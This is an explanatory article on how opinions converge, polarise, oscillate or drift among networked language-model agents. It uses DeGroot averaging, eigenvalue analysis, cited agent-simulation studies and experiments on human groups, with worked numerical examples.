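# How Opinions Converge or Drift Among AI Agents That Influence One Another

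## What is an AI agent's opinion, and how can other agents change it?

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's views change as they influence one another, and of the agreement or division that results. Its models come from psychology, mathematics and physics, and for most of their history they described people. Researchers now also apply them to AI agents, because agents increasingly read one another's text. Copies of a language model debate a diagnosis before answering, simulated users argue on simulated social networks, and some social platforms consist entirely of AI agents. The agents' opinions can converge, split into camps, swing back and forth, or move to a position none of them started with.

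To predict whether agents' opinions will converge or drift, a researcher first has to decide what counts as an agent's opinion. The answer isn't obvious, because a language model has no stored list of views to check.

### Agents, contexts and rounds

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token is in a given text. A token is a word, part of a word or a digit. To build a reply, software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The reply depends on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. It also depends on the context, which is all the text the model receives before it writes: instructions, the question, its own earlier replies and any messages from elsewhere.

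An agent is a language model together with software that gives it a role, stores its past replies and delivers its messages. Two agents can run on the same model and differ only in their contexts. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) ran twenty agents on one model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents' opening instructions made some favour a topic such as Bitcoin or veganism, some oppose it and some stay neutral.

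A network specifies which agents read which others, and a round is one step in which agents read messages and state their opinions again. In the main experiments of Yazici and colleagues, which ran for eighty rounds, the software began each round by giving every agent its standing instructions, its own last reply and the last replies of its neighbours (the agents it reads). Under these instructions, "self-confident" agents were to put 80% of the weight on their own previous opinion and "open-minded" agents 60%, with the rest split equally among the neighbours. Each agent then wrote a new statement, which its readers received in the next round.

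In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) put three agents in a ring, so that each reads only one other. All three get the same list of symptoms and first rank the possible diseases alone. In each of five further rounds, an agent sees the question, its own previous answer and its neighbour's previous answer, and ranks the diseases again. Each agent can still affect both others, because influence travels around the ring.

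Other designs differ in ways that affect the results. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026), agents post one at a time in random order, and before posting, an agent sees a random selection of up to ten posts by agents it follows. Rounds here mainly serve to record opinions. The researchers divide time into intervals and carry forward the previous score of any agent that didn't post. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied what stays in the context. In one version, an agent saw its own last message and the others' current ones. In the other, it also kept seeing its first message for all twenty rounds, which gave it a fixed reference point.

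### Turning text into a score

The mathematical models work on numbers, so researchers convert an agent's text into an opinion score. The score represents the agent's position on one question, usually on a scale from 0 to 1 or from -1 to 1. To get it, researchers have a second model rate the agent's message, ask the agent to report a probability, or use the probabilities the agent's model assigns to tokens.

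A rating model works on any text and doesn't disturb the agents. Yazici and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-5-nano score each reply with a whole number from -3 (against) to 3 (for), then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. In the data, however, the rater's mistakes look the same as changes of opinion. Some raters do well. *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested its rater on 100 replies and found that it matched the majority of three human readers 84% of the time. Most of the misses were by one step on a five-step scale.

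The method of Probine and colleagues seems less reliable. They represent texts numerically and score each post by its similarity to a text in favour minus its similarity to a text against. On 100 posts about climate change, the scores correlated only moderately with human ratings. They identified strong agreement well but were noisier on sceptical posts, so a group's shift towards scepticism would be harder to track than a shift towards agreement. A study by He and colleagues used a sentiment model, which measures how favourable the tone is. That suits their question, "What kind of person is Noah?", but the model would score an angry message supporting a ban as negative.

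On a seven-step scale, one step is a sixth of the range, so slow movement does not show in a single reply. Yazici and colleagues averaged each agent's ratings over its last ten rounds to reduce noise. This is sensible, but it would also hide the changes if an agent switched sides every round.

Researchers don't need a rater if they ask the agent for a probability. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes a careful way to do this. The prompt contains the evidence and the event, and asks for a single number between 0 and 1. The researchers run it five times in a context of its own and average the answers. The separate context keeps the question from influencing anything else the model does. Pokharel and Dantu also use reported probabilities, but their agents put the numbers in the same replies that the neighbours read, so the measurement is part of the conversation.

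The probabilities a model reports depend on how one asks for them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's probabilities are coherent by computing the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against them. That profit changed with the details of the prompt even when the events stayed the same. Averaging several answers cannot raise the profit, which is one reason to ask five times and average the results.

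With access to token probabilities, an experimenter can skip the sampling altogether. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, asks a model how likely a statement is to be true, as a two-digit number, and computes the average answer over every number it could have written:

x = (1/99) × Σ (10a + b) × p(a) × p(b given a)

The sum runs over all first digits a and second digits b. Suppose a model gives probability 0.6 to 7 as the first digit and 0.4 to 8, and always writes 0 as the second. The average answer is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 80 = 74, and the score is 74/99, or about 0.75. If the model had written a single answer, it would have been 70 or 80. Repeat readings of the same context agreed to within 0.005, which makes this the most sensitive of the methods. Dhayalkar had to adapt the formula for models that split numbers into tokens differently.

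A number this precise may still not mean much. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) simulated 32 million survey answers and checked whether they stayed the same when the answer options were reworded or reordered. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the largest models scored 0.27 when the researchers read the probabilities of the first token, and 0.74 when they made the model choose one of the permitted options. The first token also carries no opinion if the model opens with "My answer is", and some providers reveal only the twenty most likely tokens.

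Results from other studies are mixed. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that first-token probabilities closely track repeated answers on fixed-option surveys, but warns against extending this to open-ended text. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) cites earlier work in which the probabilities are concentrated on fewer answers than human opinions are. The probabilities can also change between runs of the same query. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT gave a score of 3 a probability of 90% in one run and 82% in another.

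These methods probably measure slightly different things. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) explains that work on human groups distinguishes private opinions from public ones, and people may exaggerate or hold back in public. A rating model scores what an agent tells the others, while a probability read in a separate context is closer to what the agent would answer if nobody else were listening. When two experiments find different amounts of opinion change, the scoring method is one of the first things to check.

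### Opinions and preferences

An opinion about a question of fact is also different from a preference, which shows in choices. Suppose two agents both put a patient's chance of kidney disease at 30%. One orders a test and the other does not, because the first considers a missed case worse than an unnecessary test. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this distinction between what an agent believes and how it values outcomes. If a model's reported probability includes all the information it is using, its decision should add no information about the patient's true condition beyond that probability. In the paper's four medical settings, the decisions did add information, though not much for the strongest models.

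In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) studied the converse question of how well a reported probability predicts choices. They gave each model sixteen prompts about each of 500 cases, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. The cases covered kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social-science experiments. For the best models, one hidden number per case largely accounted for all the answers, and a single reported probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance. Weaker models were less consistent. They often required more certainty before acting when the prompt presented the decision as a bet, although the payoffs were equivalent.

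So one can justify using the word "opinion" for a capable model by its usefulness in predicting what the model will do, without settling whether the model believes anything. But agents whose scores agree may still make different choices. The network experiments so far mostly track stated positions, and on a topic like veganism, where the dispute is largely about values, opinions are hard to tell apart from preferences.

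### Two channels of influence

Other agents can change an agent's opinion through its context or through its training. A message works through the context. It becomes part of the text from which the model computes its reply, without changing the model's parameters. Smolin and Wilder had the same model reason about a case five separate times, then asked it repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in its answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning was in the context.

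If the software clears the context, that influence is lost. Twenty agents running on the same model may have reached twenty different positions through argument, but after a reset they all start again from the same parameters. Memory can make the influence last longer. In Chuang and colleagues' study, agents kept their memories as text in the prompt, either as a full log of everything they had read and written or as a short summary that they rewrote after each experience. With the summary, a message stays in memory only as long as the rewritten versions keep some of its content.

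In training, a developer adjusts a model's parameters so that its outputs more closely resemble some body of text or earn higher ratings. If other models produced that text, their leanings can pass into the new model without any conversation between agents. A change to the parameters affects every agent that runs on the model, and clearing an agent's context does not undo it. A retraining loop is a repeated cycle in which models learn from outputs that they or other models produced. The channels can also connect, since messages between agents may later become training data.

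### What a group can do

The table shows how the scores of four agents, A to D, change in four invented histories that all start from the same set of scores. The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are.

| Pattern | Round | A | B | C | D | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common start | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Consensus | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
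| Consensus | 11 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Polarisation | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Polarisation | 11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Oscillation | 10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Oscillation | 11 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Drift | 10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Drift | 11 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

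Agents are in consensus when they all hold the same opinion, or nearly the same by a stated measure. Yazici and colleagues, for instance, count an average final standard deviation of 0.083 as consensus. A group is polarised when it has split into camps whose members agree with one another but whose opinions are far from those of other camps. According to Starnini and colleagues, most researchers agree that polarisation is greatest when two equal camps hold opinions at opposite ends of the scale, but they have no standard way to rank less extreme cases.

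In an oscillation, the scores keep changing in a repeating cycle. Here A and D copy each other's scores every round, and so do B and C. The average and standard deviation stay the same, so anyone who recorded only those two numbers would wrongly conclude that no agent changes its opinion.

Drift is a systematic movement of the group's average opinion in one direction. In the table, every agent gains 0.01 per round, and by round 10 agent D has left the starting opinion range, the interval between the lowest and highest initial opinions. Drift can accompany any of the other patterns. It does not by itself show that the agents influenced one another. Showing influence requires a comparison with a solo run, in which the same agents go through the same rounds seeing only their own earlier text.

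### Where the models come from

The psychologist John French modeled influence in groups mathematically in *A Formal Theory of Social Power* (1956), and in 1959 the mathematician Frank Harary found a criterion for when French's groups become unanimous. The statistician Morris DeGroot gave the idea its general form in *Reaching a Consensus* (1974): each person's next opinion is a weighted average of current opinions. Language models later made it possible to simulate such groups with agents that exchange opinions in ordinary prose. In an early example from 2023, Chuang and colleagues had ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 exchange tweets about the claim that global warming is a conspiracy. Two agents started at each of five positions, from -2 (strongly negative about the claim) to 2 (strongly positive). After 100 exchanges between pairs, all ten were at -2, whereas averaging their starting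 positions with equal weights would have put them at 0.

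## When does repeated averaging end in agreement, and on what?

The figure of 0 for the ten tweeting agents comes from the simplest case of DeGroot's rule, in which every agent gives all opinions the same weight. In general the weights can differ. An influence weight is the share of an agent's next opinion that comes from a given agent, itself included. No weight is negative, each agent's weights sum to one, and they stay the same in every round. Agent i's next opinion is then

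xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

where xⱼ(t) is agent j's opinion score in round t and wᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to j. With the weights in a matrix W, one row per listening agent, the update for the whole group is x(t+1) = W x(t). After t rounds the scores are x(t) = Wᵗ x(0), so the weights and the starting scores determine everything that follows. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) calls this the standard model for reaching consensus through averaging, and Probine and colleagues start from it when they model networks of language-model agents.

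Take three agents, A, B and C. A and C never read each other, and both read B.

| Listening agent | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A, B and C start at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. In the first round, A moves to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. B moves to 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.525. C moves to 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45.

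| Round | A | B | C | Mean | Gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.525 | 0.450 | 0.525 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.563 | 0.525 | 0.488 | 0.525 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.544 | 0.525 | 0.506 | 0.525 | 0.038 |

The three agents' scores are converging on 0.525, although their starting mean was 0.6. None of the agents has a leaning of its own, so a fall in a group's mean is not enough to show that something outside the conversation influenced the group.

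### Averaging never widens the opinion range

An agent's next opinion is a weighted sum of current opinions, where no weight is negative and the weights sum to one. If every opinion in that sum were replaced by the highest current opinion, M, no term would get smaller and the total would be M. The agent's next opinion is therefore at most M. By the same argument, it is at least m, the lowest current opinion. This holds for every agent in every round, so no agent's opinion can leave the starting range.

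Averaging can't move a group outside the range of its starting opinions, so a group that starts between 0.3 and 0.9 and ends at 0.95 did something other than average. A final opinion inside the range can also be evidence against averaging, though weaker. Chuang and colleagues' ten agents ended at -2, the lowest starting score, which only two of them had held. A weighted average could produce that result only if the other eight agents' starting opinions had zero weight.

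### Two conditions for consensus

Repeated averaging cannot widen the range of opinions, but it might never shrink it either. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, state the standard result from Markov chain theory that opinions in a strongly connected network settle, whatever the starting opinions, if and only if the network is aperiodic. When opinions settle, all agents hold the same one.

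A network is strongly connected if a chain of influence leads from every agent to every other, as it does from A through B to C. Two groups that ignore each other have no such chain, and each can settle on an opinion of its own. Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, explains why the chains force agreement once opinions stop moving. Suppose they stopped at different values. Some agent at the lowest value must give weight to an agent above it, or no influence from above could ever reach the agents at the bottom. But then its next opinion would be higher, so it hadn't stopped moving. (Strong connection is more than consensus strictly requires. If everyone copies one agent who reads nobody, they all agree too.)

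A cycle is a chain of influence that returns to the agent it started from, and a network is aperiodic if no whole number above 1 divides the lengths of all its cycles. Two agents who only copy each other, like the pairs in the earlier example of oscillation, fail this condition and swap opinions forever. A strongly connected network is aperiodic if even one agent gives some weight to its own last opinion, because self-weight is a cycle of length 1. In Pokharel and Dantu's ring of three, the agents see their own previous answers, so the condition holds if at least one of them gives its answer some weight. If none did, the agents would keep passing the three opinions around the ring forever.

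Agents can also reach consensus without giving any weight to their own opinions. In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, the first agent splits its weight between the second and third, the second copies the first, and the third copies the second. The agents reach consensus because the network has a cycle of length 2 and another of length 3.

The two conditions guarantee that, after enough rounds, every agent's opinion contains some share of every starting opinion. For A, B and C this takes two rounds: A's opinion is then 37.5% its own starting opinion, 50% B's and 12.5% C's. Let ε be the smallest such share for any agent. Every opinion then includes at least ε of both the lowest and the highest starting opinions, so the highest opinion has fallen, and the lowest has risen, by at least ε times the width of the starting range. The width is therefore at most 1 − 2ε times what it was. The same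 argument applies to every later pair of rounds, so the width approaches zero. In this example ε is 0.125, which guarantees that the width shrinks by at least a quarter every two rounds, though it actually shrinks much faster.

### Which opinion the group settles on

An agent's influence share, sᵢ, is the fraction of the final consensus that comes from its starting opinion. To find the shares, look for a weighted average of the group's opinions that a round of averaging leaves unchanged. It has to satisfy s · x(t+1) = s · x(t) for any opinions whatever. Since x(t+1) = W x(t), this means

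sW = s

The vector s is the left eigenvector of W with eigenvalue 1, scaled so that its entries sum to one. The weighted average s · x therefore stays the same in every round. Once everyone holds the same opinion, that opinion equals the weighted average, so the consensus is s · x(0).

For A, the equation is s_A = 0.5 s_A + 0.25 s_B, which gives s_A = 0.5 s_B. Similarly, s_C = 0.5 s_B. Since the three shares sum to one, they are 0.25 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for C, and the consensus is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.525. The group ends below its original mean because B started lowest and has twice the influence of A or C.

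For one agent, the condition is sᵢ = s₁w₁ᵢ + s₂w₂ᵢ + … + sₙwₙᵢ, so an agent gains more influence from being read by agents who are themselves influential. Golub and Jackson point out that Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links they receive, uses the same idea. If all reading is mutual and each agent gives equal weight to everyone it reads, an agent's influence share is proportional to the number of agents it reads.

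The group's mean stays constant, whatever the starting opinions, only if the columns of W sum to one as well as the rows. A column contains all the weight that one agent receives, and the sum of next round's opinions is found by multiplying each current opinion by its column total and adding the results. In the example the column totals are 0.75, 1.5 and 0.75, so B has more than an equal share of influence. Wolitzky's corresponding theorem is that everyone has equal influence exactly when both rows and columns sum to one. If B stopped using its own opinion and gave half its weight to A and half to C, all three columns would sum to one and the consensus would be 0.6.

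Predicting the consensus also requires knowing the order in which agents update. The rule assumes that everyone updates at once, but many experiments have agents post in turn. If A updates first, then B using A's new opinion, then C using B's, the influence shares become 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, and the same weights and starting opinions now lead to a consensus of 0.5. Banerjee and Compte (2022), in *Consensus and Disagreement*, make the general point that under DeGroot's rule the outcome depends on who speaks when.

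### How fast disagreement shrinks

The starting opinions in the example are a sum of three patterns:

(0.9, 0.3, 0.6) = 0.525 × (1, 1, 1) + 0.15 × (1, 0, −1) + 0.225 × (1, −1, 1)

A round of averaging multiplies each pattern by a fixed number, called its eigenvalue and written λ. The first pattern is the consensus and has eigenvalue 1, so it never changes. The second, in which A and C sit on opposite sides of B, has eigenvalue 0.5 and halves every round. The third, in which B sits opposite both A and C, has eigenvalue 0 and disappears after one round. This is why the opinion range shrinks from 0.6 to 0.15 in the first round and only halves after that.

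In any network that meets the two conditions, the slowest disagreement to disappear belongs to the second eigenvalue, λ₂, the one with the second-largest absolute value. In the long run

halving time = ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

Disagreement halves in one round when the second eigenvalue, λ₂, is 0.5, in 6.6 rounds when it is 0.9, and in 69 rounds when it is 0.99. Yazici and colleagues instructed their "self-confident" agents to keep 80% of the weight on their own opinions. If twenty agents all read one another and actually followed that instruction, λ₂ would be about 0.79 and disagreement would halve roughly every three rounds. If they kept 60%, like the "open-minded" agents, it would halve every 1.3 rounds.

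Self-weight of this size therefore slows agreement only slightly, and separate camps slow it much more. Golub and Jackson explain that convergence is slow when groups listen mostly to their own members or when few links connect them. If a group has two equal camps whose members spread 99% of their weight evenly over their own camp and 1% over the other, each camp agrees internally after one round, but λ₂ is 0.98 and the gap between the camps takes 34 rounds to halve. Two thirds of the gap would remain after twenty rounds, the length of He and colleagues' conversations. An experimenter who stopped there could easily report lasting polarisation in a group that was moving towards consensus.

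### What small errors do

All of this assumes that agents compute their averages exactly. Suppose C's opinion comes out 0.01 too high in every round. C's influence share is 0.25, so the weighted average s · x rises by 0.0025 per round. Averaging spreads the rise to everyone, and nothing in the rule reverses it. If all three agents made the same error, the weighted average would rise by 0.01 per round until it reached the top of the scale.

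Banerjee and Compte prove a general version of this. They add an error to what each agent hears from its neighbours and let part of that error persist over time. Under pure DeGroot averaging, one agent's error raises the others' opinions, which raise its own again, and long-run opinions grow without limit. Agents can limit the effect of these errors by always keeping some weight on their starting opinions, but then they no longer reach full consensus. Errors that are random from round to round do less harm. *Behavior and Sublinear Algorithm for Opinion Disagreement on Noisy Social Networks* (2026) finds that such errors leave opinions fluctuating around their weighted average instead of settling.

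This seems to me the rule's most important weakness when applied to language models, because a model with a slight leaning on a topic could add the same small error to every reply. Even a leaning too small to notice in one message could then determine the opinion a long conversation ends on.

### When a large crowd finds the truth

Golub and Jackson study whether the consensus is close to the correct answer, when there is one. They suppose that each agent starts with the truth plus an independent error with mean zero. They show that, as the group grows, the consensus approaches the truth if and only if the largest influence share shrinks to zero.

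The reason is short. If each starting error has variance v, the error of the consensus has variance

v × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Let S be the largest share. The sum in brackets is at least S², and since the shares add up to one, it is at most S. So the sum goes to zero exactly when S does. With equal shares the variance is v/n, the lowest possible for errors of equal variance.

A single hub can make a large group's consensus much less accurate. Suppose the hub weights all 100 agents equally, itself included, and each of the other 99 gives half its weight to the hub and half to itself. The hub's influence share is then about a third, and the consensus is only about as accurate as the average of 8.5 independent agents. However many more agents join, it never becomes more accurate than the average of nine. Golub and Jackson prove that a crowd's accuracy must be limited in this way whenever a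 small group keeps receiving a fixed amount of weight, directly or indirectly, from everybody else as the crowd grows.

An agent can dominate even if few others read it. In another of their examples, the agents stand in a line, and each gives most of its weight to the one before it. Say that weight is 90%, and the other 10% goes to the agent behind. The first agent has no one before it, so it gives the 90% to itself. In a long line, it then holds 89% of the influence. Only one other agent reads it, so its influence wouldn't show up in a count of its readers, or even of its readers' readers.

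How quickly agents agree doesn't predict how accurate they will be, either. Agents who all copy one agent agree after a single round, whether or not that agent was right. Agents who keep 99% of the weight on their own opinions and spread the rest evenly will get close to the truth if there are enough of them, but they need about 69 rounds to halve their disagreement.

Independence of errors is a strong assumption for AI agents. If the errors of every pair of agents have a correlation of 0.5, the average of even an enormous crowd with equal influence shares is only as accurate as the average of two independent agents. Copies of one model may well have errors this correlated, since they share the same training.

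### Counting the same evidence twice

If agents start with independent, normally distributed estimates, an ideal reasoner who hears several of them would average them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This justifies only the first round of averaging, because the estimates are no longer independent after it.

In the example, B's opinion after one round already contains a quarter of A's starting opinion. When A reads B again, A gets some of its own evidence back and treats it as B's. After two rounds, A's starting opinion makes up 37.5% of A's opinion, and a third of that part came back through B. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) uses the term "persuasion bias" for this failure to allow for repetition. The bias makes an agent's influence depend on how well connected it is, as well as how accurate it is. If all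 the starting estimates are equally good, the repetitions cancel out only when the columns of W sum to one.

An ideal reasoner would work out which parts of a message are new. That requires knowing who reads whom and how everyone else reasons, which is hard in all but the smallest networks.

### How well the rule describes people

Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, tested double counting. They put students in Barcelona into groups of four, gave each a noisy private estimate of an unknown number, and had them exchange estimates for sixteen rounds through a network that everyone could see. Participants were paid more the closer they came to the number. In the uneven network, if each person averages everything they see equally, the four members' shares of influence should be 38%, 7%, 19% and 36%. The shares estimated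 from the last eight rounds were 36%, 7%, 22% and 34%.

The match is close, even on a detail that a simple count of readers would get wrong. The third and fourth participants each had two readers besides themselves, but the fourth had far more influence because one of those readers was the person everybody read. The rule was less accurate about consensus, since estimates moved closer together but no group ended with four identical numbers.

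In a similar earlier experiment, Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (*Influential listeners*, 2012) found instead that listening to many people also raises a person's influence. In their uneven network, the rule predicts influence shares of 42%, 10%, 16% and 32%, but they measured 27%, 20%, 22% and 31%. Brandts and colleagues then tested the same network with their own procedure and got 46%, 3%, 21% and 29%, much nearer the prediction. I lean towards the rule here, though the conflict suggests that details of the procedure matter.

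When people can pass on only a yes-or-no guess, the DeGroot-style rule is to follow the majority of what they see. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, tested this rule with 665 villagers in India and 350 university students in Mexico, arranged in networks of seven. They estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students reasoned like ideal statisticians and that the rest followed the rule, so how well it describes people may depend on the population.

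Individual decisions are also easier to predict than the consensus a group reaches. In Grimm and Mengel (2018), *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks*, the DeGroot rule was consistent with more individual decisions than the ideal-reasoner model, but each model correctly predicted only about 25% to 30% of the consensus beliefs. Participants discounted neighbours whose information overlapped, but more crudely than an ideal reasoner would.

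The newest evidence is less favourable. In *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026) had people in networks of 18 guess repeatedly which of two colours was the true one. Each had a private clue that was right 70% of the time. Neither model fitted, and giving extra weight to people's own opinions didn't make the DeGroot rule fit. Participants too often stuck to their first guess when it was in the minority among those they could see, and too rarely copied better-informed neighbours.

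In one of these networks, nine people could see only one central person. Giving that person no private clue, and telling everyone so, eliminated over 70% of the errors that central people had made after starting in the minority. The others also copied the central person more. The weight people gave a neighbour therefore depended on what they knew about the neighbour's evidence, whereas DeGroot's weights are fixed in advance.

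DeMarzo and colleagues' model also predicts that people's political opinions on many issues should line up on a single left-right scale. Near the end of the process, only the pattern of disagreement that fades most slowly is left, and it is the same on every issue. In the example, A and C would be at opposite ends on every topic, with B between them. Page (2020), in *An indirect test of the persuasion bias*, checked this prediction with a large survey taken just before a French presidential election and found opinions far from one-dimensional. The public isn't a closed group that debates a fixed set of issues for long enough, so this is evidence against applying the model to the public more than against its mathematics.

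## Which fixed rules leave agents divided or oscillating?

Repeated averaging reliably leads to consensus, which makes lasting disagreement hard to explain. In the 1960s the psychologist Robert Abelson found that a broad class of models all ended in universal agreement, and asked "what on earth one must assume" to get the lasting splits seen in real communities. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) reviews several answers. Even a rule that stays the same in every round can prevent agreement, and examples with two or three agents are usually enough to show how.

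### Agents who copy each other

Two agents who copy each other, as in the earlier examples, swap opinions forever. If they start at 0.2 and 0.8, each is 0.3 away from the mean of 0.5. Each round flips the signs of these deviations without shrinking them, so the corresponding eigenvalue of the update matrix is −1.

If each agent now keeps a weight of 0.1 on its own last opinion, the eigenvalue becomes 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the first agent's opinion goes from 0.2 to 0.74, 0.31 and 0.65 as it approaches 0.5. The agents still switch sides of 0.5 every round, but the gap between them halves about every three rounds.

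Two teams can also swap opinions forever. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, consider two teams of m agents in which everyone reads the whole of the other team and nobody on their own. After one round, each agent holds the other team's average, and the two averages then swap every round. If agents also count their own opinion, with the same weight as each one they read, the gap between the team averages is multiplied by −(m − 1)/(m + 1) each round. That factor is 0 for two single agents, who agree at once, but about −0.96 for two teams of fifty. After twenty rounds, fifty writing agents and fifty reviewing agents would still be switching sides, with almost half of their original gap left.

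Proskurnikov and Tempo state the general result that opinions in a periodic, strongly connected network oscillate for almost all starting values. The exceptions are coincidences, such as when two agents who copy each other start with the same opinion.

Whether self-weight stops oscillation depends on which agents have it. Suppose a third agent gives half its weight to itself and half to the first of the two copying agents, and neither of them reads it. The third agent ends up alternating between 0.4 and 0.6 forever. Two oscillating agents can keep any number of readers oscillating in this way.

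The swapping also requires both agents to update at the same time. If the first copies the second before the second has moved, both hold 0.8 and stay there. But taking turns doesn't always prevent oscillation. Suppose A copies C, B copies A, and C copies B, starting with A at 0.2, B at 0.5 and C at 0.8. If they update in the order A, B, C, all three hold 0.8 after one round. If they update in the order B, A, C, the first round leaves A at 0.8 and the other two at 0.2, the second leaves A at 0.2 and the other two at 0.8, and they alternate between these two states forever.

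Updating one randomly chosen agent at each step prevents this oscillation. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018), the group then reaches consensus with probability one exactly when averaging with the expected weights would produce consensus. In a group of n agents, each agent is chosen on average once every n steps and otherwise keeps its opinion. The expected weight on its own opinion is therefore at least 1 − 1/n, which rules out periodicity. Consensus then requires only that some agent's influence reach everyone, directly or through others. The final opinion depends partly on chance, so the two copying agents both end at 0.2 or both at 0.8, with equal probability.

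### Agents who move too far

Keeping a weight of 0.1 on one's own opinion is the same as moving 90% of the way to the other agent. In general, let each of two agents move a fraction e of the way:

x_A(t+1) = x_A(t) + e × (x_B(t) − x_A(t))

and likewise for B. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that each round multiplies the gap by 1 − 2e. The table gives the first agent's opinion when the two start at 0.2 and 0.8.

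| Fraction e | Behaviour | Example | Opinion in rounds 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 0.5 | Smooth approach | 0.25 | 0.200, 0.350, 0.425, 0.463 |
| Exactly 0.5 | Agreement in one round | 0.5 | 0.200, 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Damped oscillation | 0.9 | 0.200, 0.740, 0.308, 0.654 |
| Exactly 1 | Permanent oscillation | 1 | 0.200, 0.800, 0.200, 0.800 |
| Above 1 | Growing oscillation | 1.1 | 0.200, 0.860, 0.068, 1.018 |

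The agents overshoot because each one closes the gap as if the other's opinion were fixed. When e is above 1, an agent's weight on its own opinion is negative, so the update is no longer an average and opinions can leave the starting range. Cutting opinions off at 0 and 1 stops them from diverging forever, but with e at 1.1 the two agents would eventually swap 0 and 1 every round, which an observer could easily mistake for pure copying.

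In a larger group, many small moves can add up to an over-reaction. Suppose each agent adds up separate moves, each a fraction e of the way towards one neighbour, and moves by the total. Olfati-Saber and colleagues analyse this rule with a matrix called the Laplacian, which has each agent's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each neighbour. Each round multiplies each pattern of disagreement by 1 − eμ, where μ is that pattern's eigenvalue. If neighbours all read each other and the network is connected, the group converges whenever e is below 2 divided by the largest μ.

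For two agents, the largest μ is 2, so the limit on e is 1, as in the table. For ten agents who all read one another, it is 10, so the limit is 0.2. If each agent moves a tenth of the way towards each of the other nine, they agree after one round. If each moves a fifth of the way, they oscillate permanently, and if each moves any further, the disagreement grows. A reaction that is cautious between two agents is therefore far too strong in a group of ten. Agents avoid this if they respond to the average of the messages instead of to each one in full.

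### Agents who react to old messages

Delay can cause overshooting even when agents move slowly. Olfati-Saber and Murray (2004), in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays*, studied agents whose opinions move continuously instead of in rounds. Each agent's speed is the sum of its differences from its neighbours, as those differences stood τ units of time earlier. If reading is mutual and the network is connected, the agents reach consensus on their average if and only if

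τ < π / (2μ)

where μ is again the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. One unit is the time in which an agent with a single, motionless neighbour and no delay would close 63% of the gap. Two agents can tolerate a delay of up to 0.79 units, while ten who all read one another can tolerate only 0.16.

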